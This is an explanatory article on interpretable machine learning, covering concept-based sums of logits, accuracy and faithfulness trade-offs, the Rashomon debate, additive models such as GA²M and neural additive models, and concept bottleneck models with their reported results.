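# Predictions as weighted sums of named concepts: how they are built and what they cost in accuracy and faithfulness

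## What it means to write a prediction as a sum of named parts

A neural network classifier takes an input, such as a photograph, and gives every possible label a raw score, called a logit. A standard formula turns the logits into probabilities, and the label with the highest logit gets the highest probability. The network computes each logit through a long series of calculations with millions of learned numbers, and looking at those numbers reveals little about why a photograph scored high for "warbler". Interpretability research studies how to make such models understandable to people. One branch tries to write the logit as a short sum of named terms, with one term for a yellow breast, for example, and another for a thin beak. Engineers can build a network that computes its output this way or fit such a sum to an existing network. Researchers hope that either approach will let people find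 a model's errors, correct them, and check what its decisions rest on.

### The sum that is already there

Most classifiers end in a sum anyway. Wong, Santurkar and Mądry (2021), in *Leveraging Sparse Linear Layers for Debuggable Deep Networks*, treat a deep network as a "deep feature extractor" followed by a linear "decision layer". The extractor, often called the backbone, turns the photograph into a list of numbers h₁, h₂, …, h_d, the activations of d artificial neurons. The decision layer multiplies each activation by a learned weight and adds up the results. For label k:

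logit_k = w_k1·h₁ + w_k2·h₂ + … + w_kd·h_d + b_k

The constant b_k is the bias, which raises or lowers the label's logit by the same amount for every photograph. The formula is exact, so the logit of an ordinary classifier is already a sum of contributions.

A sum is hard to interpret when its terms are numerous and have no names. In a standard image network for ImageNet, a large collection of photographs of everyday objects and animals, the decision layer uses 2,048 neurons. To test how well people understand such a sum, Wong and colleagues showed crowd workers visualisations of five neurons that the layer used for some label, with the weights but without the label, and asked which of three photographs matched best. Workers picked the photograph that the model scored highest 35.6% of the time, when guessing would give 33.3%. The researchers then refitted the decision layer so that most weights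 were zero and each label used only 20 to 30 neurons. Workers now picked the model's highest-scoring photograph 63% of the time, and the network's accuracy fell only from 74.0% to 72.2%.

Keeping only the largest terms of the original sum would not have worked as well. When Wong and colleagues kept only the ten neurons with the largest weights for each label, accuracy dropped from 74.0% to 58.5%, because the many small terms together made up much of the prediction.

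### What changes when the terms get names

*Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (Madsen, Ismail and colleagues, 2026), a paper from the company Guide Labs, defines a concept as a variable that the model computes with, paired with a human-readable description of what the variable represents. A sum of named parts needs both, but the arithmetic doesn't guarantee that the description matches the variable.

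Suppose a bird classifier works with three concepts, each scored between 0 (absent) and 1 (clearly present). For one photograph, the "warbler" logit comes out like this:

| Part | Score | Weight | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yellow breast | 0.9 | 2.0 | +1.8 |
| Thin beak | 0.8 | 1.0 | +0.8 |
| Webbed feet | 0.1 | −3.0 | −0.3 |
| Bias | | | −0.5 |
| Remainder | | | +0.7 |
| **Logit** | | | **2.5** |

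A concept's contribution is its score times its weight, as in *VLG-CBM* (Srivastava, Yan and Weng, 2024). The remainder is the part of the logit that no concept accounts for. It might come from the tail, the posture or the background, but the table doesn't show its source.

A concept's weight is the same for every photograph, but its contribution also depends on how strongly the classifier detects the concept in that photograph. Webbed feet have a large negative weight for "warbler", yet they subtract only 0.3 here because the classifier found almost no sign of them. In a photograph of a duck with a webbed-feet score of 0.95, the same weight would subtract 2.85. Real networks also produce negative contributions. When *CE-FAM* (2025) split up a network's prediction of "indigo bunting", a blue bird, the concept "yellow" had one of the largest contributions, and it was negative.

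The size of a contribution depends on where the score's zero is set. If the average bird photograph scores 0.4 for yellow breast and the engineers measure scores from that average, the contribution shrinks from 1.8 to (0.9 − 0.4) × 2.0 = 1.0, the bias rises by 0.8, and the logit is still 2.5. Srivastava and colleagues rescale their scores in roughly this way, so their contributions compare a photograph with an average one. Logits also matter only in comparison with each other, so if a yellow breast adds 1.8 to "yellow wagtail" as well, it does nothing to favour the warbler over the wagtail.

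The names can come from the design of the network, when engineers train it to predict the concepts and compute the logit from those scores. They can also come from rewriting the last layer of a finished network. Yeh, Kim and Ravikumar (2022), in *Human-Centered Concept Explanations for Neural Networks*, describe the steps. An analyst collects photographs with and without yellow breasts and finds the direction c₁ in the space of activations that best separates them, then does the same for the other concepts. The analyst next approximates the weights for "warbler" as a mixture of these directions:

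w ≈ α₁c₁ + α₂c₂ + … + α_m c_m

Multiplying both sides by the activations turns each term into a concept's contribution. *Disentangled Explanations of Neural Network Predictions by Finding Relevant Subspaces* (2022) calls the method Interpretable Basis Decomposition. The equation is approximate because the directions miss part of w. This remainder, multiplied by the activations, still contributes to the logit.

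### Three ways to fall short

People ask at least three different things of a named sum, and they are easy to run together.

**Accuracy cost** is the drop in predictive performance from an unconstrained model to one that uses named concepts, with the same data and backbone. If the unconstrained network gets 88 of 100 test photographs right and the named-concept model gets 84, the accuracy cost is four percentage points. *AnyBottle* (2026), a method for working with as few concepts as possible, reports accuracy cost as the gap to an unconstrained "teacher" network.

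The bird classifier can be much less accurate than an unconstrained network even when its concepts are accurately named and it has no remainder. Suppose its logit is 1.8, exactly the sum of the bias and the three concepts' contributions. A yellow wagtail also has a yellow breast, a thin beak and no webbing. If its photograph gets the same three scores as the warbler's, it gets the same logits too, whatever weights the engineers choose. The unconstrained network could have used the wagtail's long tail to tell them apart. *The Standard Interpretable Model* (Barbiero, De Felice and colleagues, 2026) states more generally that concepts computed from an input cannot hold more information about the answer than the input does, and that a simple formula may fail to extract all the information the concepts hold. A model can therefore lose accuracy because it has too few concepts or because a weighted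 sum is too simple.

**Decomposition fidelity** is how closely the stated contributions add up to the output of the model they are meant to explain. It can be the only thing that fails. For example, an analyst might fit a three-concept sum to the unconstrained network after training. The concepts are named correctly, and accuracy is unchanged because the network still makes the predictions. But the analyst's sum is 1.8, which is 0.7 below the network's logit of 2.5. An error like this can change which label ranks first. If the network gives "yellow wagtail" a logit of 2.1 and the analyst's sum for that label is also 2.1, the explanation ranks the wagtail first while the network ranks the warbler first.

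**Label fidelity** is how well a component's name describes the information the component carries. If most warblers in the training photographs sat among leaves, the score named "yellow breast" might actually rise with green foliage. The photograph has foliage in it, so the score would still be 0.9, the contribution 1.8 and the sum 2.5. Accuracy on test photographs from the same collection would not suffer. The wrong name would go unnoticed until someone photographed a warbler away from foliage, such as on a telephone wire, and the score dropped even though the bird's breast was yellow.

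*On the Faithfulness of Post-Hoc Concept Bottleneck Models* (Schmalwasser, Blunk and colleagues, 2026) shows how such mismatches can arise and how completely accuracy can hide them. Few image collections come with concept labels, so researchers often use another AI model to label the images. That model's random mistakes tend to cancel out in training, but systematic ones, such as marking "boat" wherever there is water, do not.

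To test directly whether concept scores matched their names, the researchers used synthetic drawings of single objects, such as a red striped square, for which the true concepts are known. They trained concept layers in several ways, and in each case the final layer identified the objects with 99% to 100% accuracy. They then replaced that final layer with the correct rule from concepts to objects, which should not change accuracy if the concept scores are sound. Accuracy did not change for concepts learned on the same kind of drawing, but it fell to 21% for concepts learned on abstract patterns. For concepts labelled by an object detector, it fell from 100% to 4%, when guessing would give 2.8%. The final layers had learned to get the right answers from wrongly named scores, and the ordinary accuracy figures did not reveal this. The detector had learned from natural images and often missed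 the concepts in plain shapes on a white background, so this was a harsh test and the 4% is not an estimate for bird photographs.

Label fidelity is the hardest of the three to measure. Measuring accuracy loss and decomposition fidelity takes only the models' outputs and the correct labels, but for real photographs there is usually no ground truth for what a score encodes. *CE-FAM* reports the same problem for contributions and judges them by eye. Barbiero and colleagues propose a check that needs less information. It changes the attribute and tests whether the score changes as a person's judgement would. They made copies of a handwritten digit in increasingly strong red and tested three image-and-text models of the kind researchers use to label concepts. The models' rankings of the copies by redness mostly differed from one another and were far from the true order. For two of the models,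 swapping the order of the same two pictures could change the answer.

### Why an exact sum proves little by itself

Decomposition fidelity, by contrast, is easy to make perfect. Define the remainder as the logit minus everything else:

remainder = logit − (contributions + bias)

The remainder is the logit minus the sum of the contributions and the bias, so the contributions, bias and remainder add up to the logit exactly, for every photograph and any choice of contributions. For example, suppose random scores and weights replace the bird classifier's three concepts, giving contributions of 0.3 × 1.0, 0.6 × (−2.0) and 0.5 × 0.4. These add up to −0.7, and the bias of −0.5 brings the total to −1.2. The remainder becomes 3.7, and the logit is still 2.5. Labeling the first contribution "yellow breast" would not change the sum.

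Several existing methods write a model's output as an exact sum. Madsen and colleagues split a language model's last internal state into a part made of labelled concepts, a part made of learned directions without labels, and a remainder defined as the state minus the other two, so each logit is exactly the sum of three terms. *Multi-dimensional concept discovery (MCD)* (2023) gets an exact sum by counting everything outside its discovered concepts as one more concept. In SHAP, a widely used method for explaining trained models, a baseline plus all the contributions equals the model's output by design. The lecture slides *Interpretable Machine Learning* list this among SHAP's defining properties as "local accuracy".

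Madsen and colleagues write that if the remainder accounts for most of the prediction, the decomposition is "algebraically exact but practically vacuous". They therefore train the model to keep the remainder small, and they report the fraction of the logit that comes from the concept terms, counting each term by its absolute size. By that formula, the original bird example scores 2.3 / (2.3 + 0.7), or 77%, and the random version scores 0.7 / (0.7 + 3.7), or 16%. This fraction is far more informative than exactness. However, Madsen and colleagues also count the unlabelled directions as concepts, so a high value shows that the remainder is small but not that named concepts account for the prediction.

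Yeh and colleagues describe another check, the completeness score, which measures how much of a model's accuracy above guessing one can recover from the concept scores alone, with 1 meaning all of it. In their example, a model's output depends on whether an odd or even number of yes-or-no features is present. The score is 1 when every feature has a concept but drops to 0 when a single concept is missing, because the missing feature alone can flip every answer.

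Neither check shows whether a name is right, and forbidding the remainder does not solve this problem. For example, a network with two neurons might have the logit 2h₁ − h₂. We can mix the neurons arbitrarily into two new scores, A = h₁ + h₂ and B = h₁ − 2h₂, which add up to the original logit. If we call A "yellow breast" and B "thin beak", the sum has no remainder and loses no accuracy, but the names are meaningless.

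Srivastava and colleagues prove that this works in general. Draw k random concepts over a backbone with d neurons and fit the best weights. The expected squared error in copying any linear last layer is then at most

λ_max · (1 − k/d) · ‖w‖²

where ‖w‖² is the sum of the original squared weights and λ_max measures how widely the activations vary. The bound shrinks steadily as k grows, and once there are as many random concepts as neurons the error is zero. Schmalwasser and colleagues argue that far fewer can be enough, because the activations of real networks tend to vary in many fewer directions than they have neurons. *Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models* had shown the effect by experiment in 2021. Its models had to say whether a digit was odd or even from randomly generated concepts, and as the number of concepts grew they approached the 99% accuracy of a model that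 worked from the pixels.

To remedy this, Srivastava and colleagues recommend allowing only a few concepts per label, which helps, but not reliably. On photographs of bird species, with an average of five concepts per species, random concepts reached 68.9% accuracy, an earlier method with named concepts reached 53.5%, and Srivastava and colleagues' own method reached 75.8%. With a different backbone, the accuracies were 25.4%, 31.4% and 60.4%, respectively. So whether random concepts beat the earlier method's named ones depended on the backbone.

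Even when the names are sensible, the sum for a given photograph is not unique. In *Label-Free Concept Bottleneck Models* (2023), the language model GPT-3 proposes the concepts. Running that step again changed the number of concepts from 4,523 to 4,380, and accuracy only from 71.95% to 71.89%. The concepts and contributions in the sum for the same photograph could still be quite different.

### Do the numbers hold, and are the names right?

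If it is not enough for the parts to add up to the prediction, a better test is to change something and see what happens. Madsen and colleagues base their definition of an inherently interpretable model on this idea and distinguish two kinds of faithfulness.

The numbers in the sum are causally faithful if the concept variables are part of the computation that produces the output, and the contributions predict, within a stated tolerance, how much the logit will change when a concept's value is changed. The change must be of a kind that training has prepared the model for. In the bird example, changing "yellow breast" from 0.9 to 0 should lower the logit by 1.8, from 2.5 to 0.7. Setting it to 50 would not be a fair test, because the model was never trained on such a value.

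Semantic faithfulness requires each concept's description to be accurate for a human reader. It also requires the concepts together to account for at least a stated share of the prediction, with the remainder reported, because correct names are of little use if they cover only a small part of what drives the output.

Each kind can hold without the other. In the foliage example, setting "yellow breast" to 0 lowers the logit by exactly 1.8, as predicted, even though the score tracks leaves. Madsen and colleagues describe a "sports" concept that also carries hidden information about gender, which researchers call leakage. The numbers behave as stated, but the name is incomplete. The reverse happens with probes, small classifiers that researchers train to detect a concept in a network's internal activations. A probe can detect yellow breasts perfectly in a network that doesn't use them, so its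 name is right but changing its score has no effect on the network's prediction.

An explanation can also add up exactly to the prediction without being causally faithful. Suppose a network adds 2.5 to the logit only when a yellow breast and a thin beak appear together. No sum of separate effects can reproduce this interaction across all photographs. For a photograph with both features, an explanation that splits the credit evenly assigns 1.25 to each, and the total is correct. But removing either feature lowers the logit by 2.5, twice what the explanation predicts.

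The remainder can also spoil the prediction. If a program recalculates it after every edit as the original network's logit minus the concepts' contributions, setting "yellow breast" to 0 raises the remainder from 0.7 to 2.5, and the output does not change. Barbiero and colleagues rule this out with a condition they call consistency, which requires the remainder to stay the same when someone edits a concept. In their example, if setting "round" to 0 lowers the "apple" logit by 0.5 in a model made only of concepts, it must also lower the logit by exactly 0.5 in the model with a remainder.

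### Four views of how to do it

Researchers disagree about where the named sum should come from. Some build additive models from the start. *From Shapley Values to Generalized Additive Models and back* describes one such family, generalized additive models, in which each input feature can have its own curved effect but features traditionally may not interact. Others make the prediction depend only on scores for concepts that people have chosen, as *Concept Bottleneck Models* proposed in 2020. Barbiero and colleagues, like Guide Labs with its language model Steerling-8B, keep a remainder alongside the concepts because no fixed vocabulary covers everything needed for a good prediction. Still others leave the finished network unchanged and fit the sum afterwards. The textbook chapter *Shapley Values* explains how to do this by dividing the difference between a prediction and the average prediction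 among the input features. *Circuit Tracing* does it by training more readable parts to imitate the network's own.

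## The view that additive models need not be less accurate

An additive model has the readable sum built in. The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin argues that such a model can often predict as well as an unrestricted one, although many researchers assume that it can't. Her argument covers every kind of interpretable model, including additive ones.

### Rudin's argument from many good models

Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, calls it a myth that accuracy and interpretability must conflict, particularly for tables of meaningful features such as a person's age or number of earlier arrests. One of her examples is COMPAS, a proprietary tool that US courts use to estimate whether a defendant will reoffend, based on more than 130 factors. On data from Broward County, Florida, three if-then rules about age, sex and earlier offences had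 similar error rates. Another example is a 2018 contest in which the credit-scoring company FICO asked entrants to build a black box and then explain it. Interpretable models did as well as black boxes on its data, and an additive model won a prize.

Her explanation starts from the fact that any collection of past cases is finite and can't single out one best model. Many models with quite different formulas make almost the same number of mistakes on it. If L is the error of the best model and ε is a small tolerance, the Rashomon set contains every model f for which

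error(f) ≤ L + ε

The Rashomon set is named after a Japanese film in which four witnesses give conflicting accounts of one event. When the set is large and its members make varied predictions, some member probably makes nearly the same predictions as a simpler function. The simpler function's error is then nearly as low, so it belongs to the set too. Suppose a curve with five bends predicts house prices well, and every curve that stays within $5,000 of it is almost as accurate. If one of those curves has only one bend, it is in the set and is much easier to read.

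The argument depends only on uncertainty in the data, not on nature being simple. *Leo Breiman, the Rashomon Effect, and the Occam Dilemma* (Rudin, 2025) traces this uncertainty to noise. For example, two patients with identical records can have different outcomes. Complex models tend to fit this noise and then do worse on new patients, so analysts restrict themselves to simpler families of models, where a larger share of the models performs about equally well.

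The same reasoning makes the argument weaker for image recognition, which has little noise of this kind because a photograph that contains a chair always contains a chair. Rudin accepts that the Rashomon effect may be weaker on such problems, and that very complex networks dominate vision and language. For images, her 2018 paper relies instead on the example of networks that add up weighted similarities between parts of a photograph and stored parts of training photographs, such as the head of a clay-colored sparrow. Rudin reports that these networks are about as accurate as the ordinary networks they started from, although the terms of their sums are pictures without names.

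### Breiman's opposite conclusion

The statistician Leo Breiman, who coined the phrase "Rashomon effect", drew a different lesson from it. Breiman (2001), in *Statistical Modeling*, considers an analyst who wants the best linear equation that uses five of a table's 30 variables. There are about 140,000 sets of five, and many of the equations usually have errors within 1% of the lowest. In the three equations he gives as examples, only one variable appears more than once, with a weight of −0.6 in the first and −13.2 in the third. An analyst who used any one equation to judge which variables matter would be relying on an arbitrary choice of equation. Breiman also found the effect in neural networks. When he trained a small one 100 times from different random starting weights, he found 32 distinct solutions with about the same error.

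He also held that accuracy generally requires complexity, and called this the Occam dilemma. His evidence compared single decision trees, which a person can read as a flow chart, with random forests, which combine the votes of many trees. These are some of the error rates on new cases:

| Data set | Random forest | Single tree |
|---|---|---|
| Diabetes | 24.2% | 25.3% |
| Glass types | 22.0% | 30.4% |
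| Breast cancer | 2.9% | 5.9% |
| Handwritten digits | 6.2% | 17.1% |
| Letters | 3.4% | 12.4% |

Breiman gave trees an A+ for interpretability and a B for prediction, and forests an F for interpretability and an A+ for prediction. His advice was to "go for predictive accuracy first, then try to understand why".

Rudin replies, 24 years later, that Breiman's simple models were simpler than they had to be. They were straight-line equations and trees from CART, a 1984 program that chooses one split at a time instead of searching for the best whole tree. Computers can now search for accurate small trees directly. Rudin also cites a comment published alongside Breiman's paper by Bruce Hoadley, who designed credit scores at Fair Isaac (now FICO). Hoadley's additive scorecard had slightly outperformed a neural network with 2,000 connection weights. Breiman answered that this result was an exception,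 but Rudin says such results are the norm.

Breiman's figures fit her account of noise fairly well. The forest gained almost nothing over CART on the diabetes data, where even the better model was wrong about a quarter of the time, and it gained most on letters and digits, where each image has one right answer. The glass data are an exception. But the comparison includes no optimised tree or additive model, so it measures only how much accuracy CART loses, and other interpretable models may lose less.

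### Adding up curves

The statisticians Trevor Hastie and Robert Tibshirani developed the generalized additive model, or GAM, in the 1980s. It has the form

g(E[y]) = β + f₁(x₁) + f₂(x₂) + … + f_p(x_p)

where E[y] is the expected outcome and g is a fixed conversion. For a yes-or-no outcome, E[y] is a probability and g turns it into log odds, so the right-hand side is a logit. Each f_j is a curve that the training program estimates from the data and shifts so that its average over the training cases is zero. A feature's contribution is the height of its curve at the value in question, which makes it a comparison with the average case. If every curve is a straight line, the model is ordinary logistic regression. The freedom to bend matters because the risk of dying from an illness, for example, may be flat until the age of 50 and then climb.

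One curve per feature can't represent an interaction. Lou, Caruana and colleagues (2013), in *Accurate Intelligible Models with Pairwise Interactions*, acknowledge that standard GAMs are significantly less accurate than models that allow interactions. Their remedy, called GA²M, adds terms for a small number of pairs:

g(E[y]) = β + Σ f_j(x_j) + Σ f_ij(x_i, x_j)

The program first fits the best model it can without pair terms. It then ranks every pair of features by how well the pair accounts for the remaining error and keeps the top few, using held-out data to choose how many. A person can still inspect a pair term, because a heat map shows its value for every combination of the two features.

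Explainable Boosting Machines use this design, building their curves from a very large number of small decision trees. Each tree uses one feature and corrects a little of the current error, and the program cycles through the features repeatedly. A feature's curve is the sum of all its trees.

### The pneumonia case

The best-known argument for additive models comes from medicine. *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) describes a mid-1990s project that trained models to predict which pneumonia patients would die, so that hospitals could admit those at high risk and treat the others as outpatients. Such models are usually judged by AUC, the chance that a model gives a randomly chosen patient who died a higher risk than a randomly chosen patient who survived. On one of the project's data sets, neural networks scored 0.86 and logistic regression 0.77.

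A less accurate method that produced readable rules learned a rule that asthma lowers the risk of dying from pneumonia. Asthmatic patients in the data did die less often than other pneumonia patients, because hospitals usually sent them straight to intensive care and the treatment worked well. A hospital that used the rule to decide whom to admit would have turned away asthmatic patients, even though being admitted was the reason for their lower death rate.

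The researchers assumed that the neural networks had learned the same thing. They knew several ways to correct for asthma but could not tell what else the networks had learned, so they chose logistic regression despite its lower accuracy.

Two decades later, Caruana and colleagues trained a GA²M on one of the old data sets, with 14,199 patients and 46 features. The model learned the asthma effect again, this time as a separate graph that a doctor can delete or redraw so that asthma raises the risk. It is hard to tell from the data how far to raise it, because most of the asthmatic patients received intensive treatment.

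In the model, chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain also seemed to lower the risk, two effects that the original project had missed. Caruana and colleagues suspect that earlier or more aggressive care explains these too. The conference abstract *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care* reports that the chest pain effect went unnoticed because the rule learner had produced no rule about it. Another graph showed that 91% of patients had a recorded heart rate of 0, the code for "not measured" or "assumed normal", and that no patient had a recorded rate between 40 and 120.

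One of the model's ten pair terms combines age and cancer. The risk rises with age among patients without cancer, but among those with cancer it is highest for the youngest, perhaps because childhood cancers differ from adult ones. Separate curves for age and cancer could not represent this pattern.

Making the models readable does not seem to have made them less accurate. The GA²M had an AUC of 0.858, the plain GAM 0.854, boosted trees 0.849 and a random forest 0.846. The comparison leaves out neural networks, but the network from the 1990s had beaten logistic regression by about 0.02 on the same data, which would put its AUC at roughly 0.86, level with the GA²M.

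On a second task, predicting which patients would return to hospital within 30 days, the GA²M again matched boosted trees, at 0.7833 against 0.7835. This model was much harder to read because it had 4,456 terms. For one patient it predicted a 93% probability of readmission, when the average was 8.9%. That difference is an increase of almost 5 in the log odds. The six largest contributions, four of which were counts of hospital stays, add up to only 1.5, and the rest is spread over the other 4,450 terms. Caruana and colleagues say that fewer than 100 terms usually matter for any one patient, but even a few dozen is a long explanation.

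### One small network per feature

In *Neural Additive Models*, Agarwal, Melnick and colleagues (2020) keep the GAM formula but replace each curve with a small neural network that takes a single feature as input. The networks are trained together, and the prediction is the sum of their outputs. Plotting each network's output against its feature shows exactly how the model computes its predictions.

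Ordinary networks were poor at learning curves with sudden jumps, which real data often contain. The researchers therefore designed a unit that multiplies its input by e^w instead of w. A weight of 4 then gives a slope of about 55, so training can produce a steep step without needing a very large weight. In a model of California house prices, the curve for longitude jumps near San Francisco and Los Angeles.

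How much accuracy the additive model lost depended on the task. For predicting deaths in intensive care, it scored 0.830 and an unrestricted neural network 0.832, on a scale where 1 is perfect. For detecting credit card fraud, the scores were 0.980 and 0.978. These differences are smaller than the variation between test runs. But the additive model's typical error was 14% larger than the unrestricted network's on house prices and 5% larger on credit scores. Neural additive models were about as accurate as Explainable Boosting Machines, so their main advantage is that engineers can build them into larger networks. For example, the researchers used one to estimate how much individual Covid-19 patients would benefit from different drugs.

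Agarwal and colleagues note that additive models are interpretable only if their features are. This rules out using them directly on photographs, where the features are pixels. A reader learns nothing from a curve for the brightness of one pixel, and a sum of single-pixel effects can't detect a beak that might appear anywhere in the picture.

### Weights that depend on the input

Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola (2018), in *Towards Robust Interpretability with Self-Explaining Neural Networks*, keep the sum but let its weights change from one input to the next:

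f(x) = θ(x)·h(x) = θ₁(x)h₁(x) + … + θ_k(x)h_k(x)

One network computes a few concept scores h(x), and another computes the weights θ(x). In the bird example, "yellow breast" could have a weight of 2.0 in one photograph and 0.5 in another, depending on what else the photograph shows. The model can therefore represent interactions that fixed weights would miss.

This freedom can also make the sum meaningless. For any black-box network F and any concept score h₁ that is never zero, we can set θ₁(x) = F(x)/h₁(x) and all the other weights to zero. The sum then equals F(x) exactly, but F's entire computation is hidden inside the weight θ₁. Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola say that without further constraints their model is no more interpretable than any deep network.

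Their constraint is a penalty during training for weights that change too quickly. If the weights near a given input were constant, a small change in the input would affect the output only through the concept scores. The penalty measures how far the model departs from this:

penalty = ‖∇f(x) − θ(x)ᵀJ_h(x)‖

Here ∇f(x) describes how the output responds to small changes in the input, and J_h(x) describes how the concept scores respond. By the product rule, the difference between the two terms is h₁∇θ₁ + … + h_k∇θ_k, the part of the output's response that comes from changes in the weights. Training minimises the prediction error plus λ times the penalty, so a larger λ makes the model behave more like a fixed weighted sum around each input. The stated weights then predict the effect of small changes in the input, but they may not predict the effect of large ones, because the weights themselves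 can change.

On MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, accuracy was 99.11% with no penalty and 98.7% with the strongest one, with other settings in between. The drop is less than half a percentage point, but it raises the error rate by almost half, from 0.89% to 1.3%. Two smaller data sets also showed a trade-off between stability and accuracy, although a mild penalty often improved accuracy slightly, probably by reducing overfitting. On CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs, the model reached 78.56%, which Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola describe as on par for networks of its size. They left larger image collections and language to future work, so their results provide little evidence about how much accuracy large networks would lose.

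The network learns the concepts while it learns to predict, and they have no names until people work out what each one means from the training images that activate it most. One of the digit concepts seemed to respond to diagonal strokes, as in a 7. The experiments tested whether the weights reflected the concepts' influence on the prediction, but not label fidelity, which is whether such descriptions are correct.

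B-cos networks reach an input-dependent sum by changing the network's basic operation. Many ordinary networks already compute f(x) = W(x)x + b(x), where the weights W(x) depend on which neurons the input activates. *B-cos LM* (2025), which applies the B-cos design to language models, points out that W(x) attributes the prediction to parts of the input but is often hard to interpret, because it also reflects patterns that have nothing to do with the task. In a B-cos network, each neuron replaces the usual weighted sum wᵀx with

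|cos(x, w)|^(B−1) · ŵᵀx

where ŵ is w scaled to length 1 and the cosine measures how well the input lines up with the weights. With B = 2, a cosine of 0.5 halves the neuron's output, while a cosine of 0.95 reduces it by only 5%. A neuron can therefore respond strongly only to inputs that resemble its weights. Training pushes the weights towards patterns that occur in the inputs, and this makes W(x) easier to read.

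Engineers had to train the first B-cos networks from scratch. They can now convert an existing network, which according to *B-cos LM* takes much less training and gives explanations that are just as faithful and interpretable. In a language model, each term of the sum belongs to a word in the text, so no one has to check what the term stands for. But the sum has no term for anything broader, such as sarcasm. Deleting a word also changes the weights W(x), so the word's contribution may differ from the effect of deleting it.

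### Finding a good model and choosing among many

Rudin's argument concludes that an accurate interpretable model probably exists. It doesn't provide a way to find one, and Rudin writes that such models "may be hard to find through optimization". The three rules that matched COMPAS came from a program that minimises

share of cases misclassified + λ × number of rules

With λ = 0.01, an extra rule is worth adding only if it reduces the error rate by at least one percentage point. Checking every possible list of rules would take impossibly long even for a fairly small data set. The program finished in under a minute only because its designers had proved theorems that let it skip most of the lists. For photographs, researchers haven't yet agreed on what counts as a simple model, so they can't begin such a search. We also can't use the argument to calculate how likely a particular task is to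 have a good interpretable model, so the only way to find out is to try to build one.

The argument relies on a large Rashomon set, which also causes the problem that worried Breiman, because equally accurate models may give different reasons for the same prediction. Feng, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Parameter-Efficient Construction of the Rashomon Slice for Concept Bottleneck Models*, studied this in concept bottleneck models, which predict from named concepts alone. They trained ten models at once on a shared backbone and penalised them for producing similar concept scores. They counted a model as equally good if its accuracy was within about 1.5 percentage points of a reference model's, both at recognising the object and at recognising the concepts.

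On photographs of 50 kinds of animal, with 85 labelled concepts, the models recognised a beaver for very different reasons. One relied mostly on the absence of concepts such as stripes, flying and desert. Another gave weight to chewing teeth and small size. In a third, the absence of hands made by far the largest contribution, and "jungle" also contributed, which the researchers regard as a spurious association. Every concept score behind these explanations was correct, so the models differed only in which correct scores they used.

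Feng and colleagues designed their method to produce such differences, but they also found differences without it. They retrained a standard model from ten random starting points and listed the ten most important concepts for each retrained model that was accurate enough. Together, these lists included 43 different concepts, whereas identical lists would have included only 10. The lists from their own method included 59. One likely reason for the variety is that the concepts overlap so much. Six yes-or-no attributes could in principle tell 64 animals apart, so 85 attributes allow many ways to identify a beaver.

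These results show plenty of equally good models for photographs, where Rudin expected the effect to be weaker. But the reference model was itself a concept bottleneck model, so the results don't show that any of the ten models matches an unrestricted network.

Rudin sees the variety as an advantage, because experts can choose the model that makes most sense to them. A developer could also choose a fairer model without losing accuracy. For example, ten of Feng and colleagues' models recognised wavy hair in photographs of faces with similar accuracy. In one model, the rate of correctly spotting wavy hair differed by only 0.1 percentage points between young people and others, while in another it differed by 5.9 points.

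The same freedom lets a developer pick the model whose explanations look most respectable and never mention the others. Each explanation would accurately describe how that model works, but a reader could easily mistake it for the only way to make the prediction. To guard against this, Feng and colleagues suggest that developers fix their selection criteria in advance and report the whole set of models alongside the one they choose.

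## Forcing the prediction through named concepts

Additive models need input features that mean something to a person, and the pixels of a photograph don't. A concept bottleneck model first turns the photograph into scores for concepts that people understand, such as "yellow breast", and then computes its output from those scores. The bottleneck is strict if the prediction relies exclusively on the predicted concepts, as *Towards Intrinsic Interpretability of Large Language Models* (2026) puts it.

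*Concept Bottleneck Models* (Koh, Nguyen and colleagues) argues for this design with the example of a radiologist who uses a neural network to grade arthritis in knee X-rays. When the network predicts severe arthritis, she may want to know whether it detected a bone spur, and whether the grade would have been lower without one. She can't find out from an ordinary network. In a concept bottleneck model, "bone spur" has a score that she can read. If the spur is really a flaw in the image, she can change the score and have the model recompute the grade. The model computes the grade only from the concept scores, so the mistaken spur can't affect it by another route.

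Predicting through named concepts is an older idea than deep learning's success. In 2009, researchers built systems that recognised faces and animals from predicted attributes, but ordinary neural networks soon became more accurate. Many researchers concluded that using concepts made predictions worse, and Koh and colleagues tested whether this was still true.

### Two stages and three ways to train them

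To convert an ordinary network, engineers resize one of its layers so that it has exactly one neuron per concept, and train each neuron to match its concept. Everything up to that layer is a function g, which computes the concept scores ĉ from the input x. Everything after it is a function f, which computes the output ŷ from the scores:

ĉ = g(x)

ŷ = f(ĉ)

If f is a single linear layer, each logit is a bias plus a weighted sum of concept scores, as in the warbler example but without a remainder. Decomposition fidelity is then perfect by design. But g is still an ordinary deep network, so the weighted sum shows how the model got from "yellow breast" to "warbler" but not how it got from the pixels to "yellow breast".

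Each training example must include the correct output and the correct value of every concept. The loss L_Y measures the error in the output, and L_C measures the error in each concept score. Koh and colleagues compare three ways of using these two losses.

In independent training, g learns to predict the concepts from the input, and f separately learns to predict the output from the true concept values. f receives g's predictions only when the model is in use, so its training did not include the kinds of mistakes g makes.

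Sequential training fits g first, then fits f on g's predictions. If g often misses thin beaks, f can learn to give "thin beak" less weight.

Joint training adjusts both parts at once to minimise

L_Y + λ · (sum of L_C over all concepts)

The number λ sets how much the concepts matter in training. At zero, training ignores them and produces an ordinary network. As λ grows very large, the result approaches that of sequential training. At values in between, training can adjust the concept scores to reduce errors in the output. This tends to improve accuracy, but it can also let the scores pick up information beyond the concepts they are named after.

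### The original results on birds and knees

Koh and colleagues tested all three schemes on two tasks. One was to identify the species in 11,788 photographs of 200 kinds of bird, using 112 yes-or-no attributes such as wing colour and beak shape. The other was to grade arthritis from 0 to 3 in 36,369 knee X-rays, using ten features that radiologists assess, such as bone spurs and narrowing of the joint space. For the X-rays, the table gives the root mean square error, a typical distance between the predicted grade and the radiologists' grade.

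| Training | Knee grade error | Bird species error |
|---|---|---|
| Independent | 0.435 | 24.0% |
| Sequential | 0.418 | 24.3% |
| Joint | 0.418 | 19.9% |
| Unconstrained network | 0.441 | 17.5% |

The bottleneck did not reduce accuracy on the knee task, where the sequential and joint models were slightly better than the unconstrained network. On the bird task, it lowered accuracy by 6.5 to 7 percentage points when the concept scores were fixed, and by 2.4 points when joint training could adjust them.

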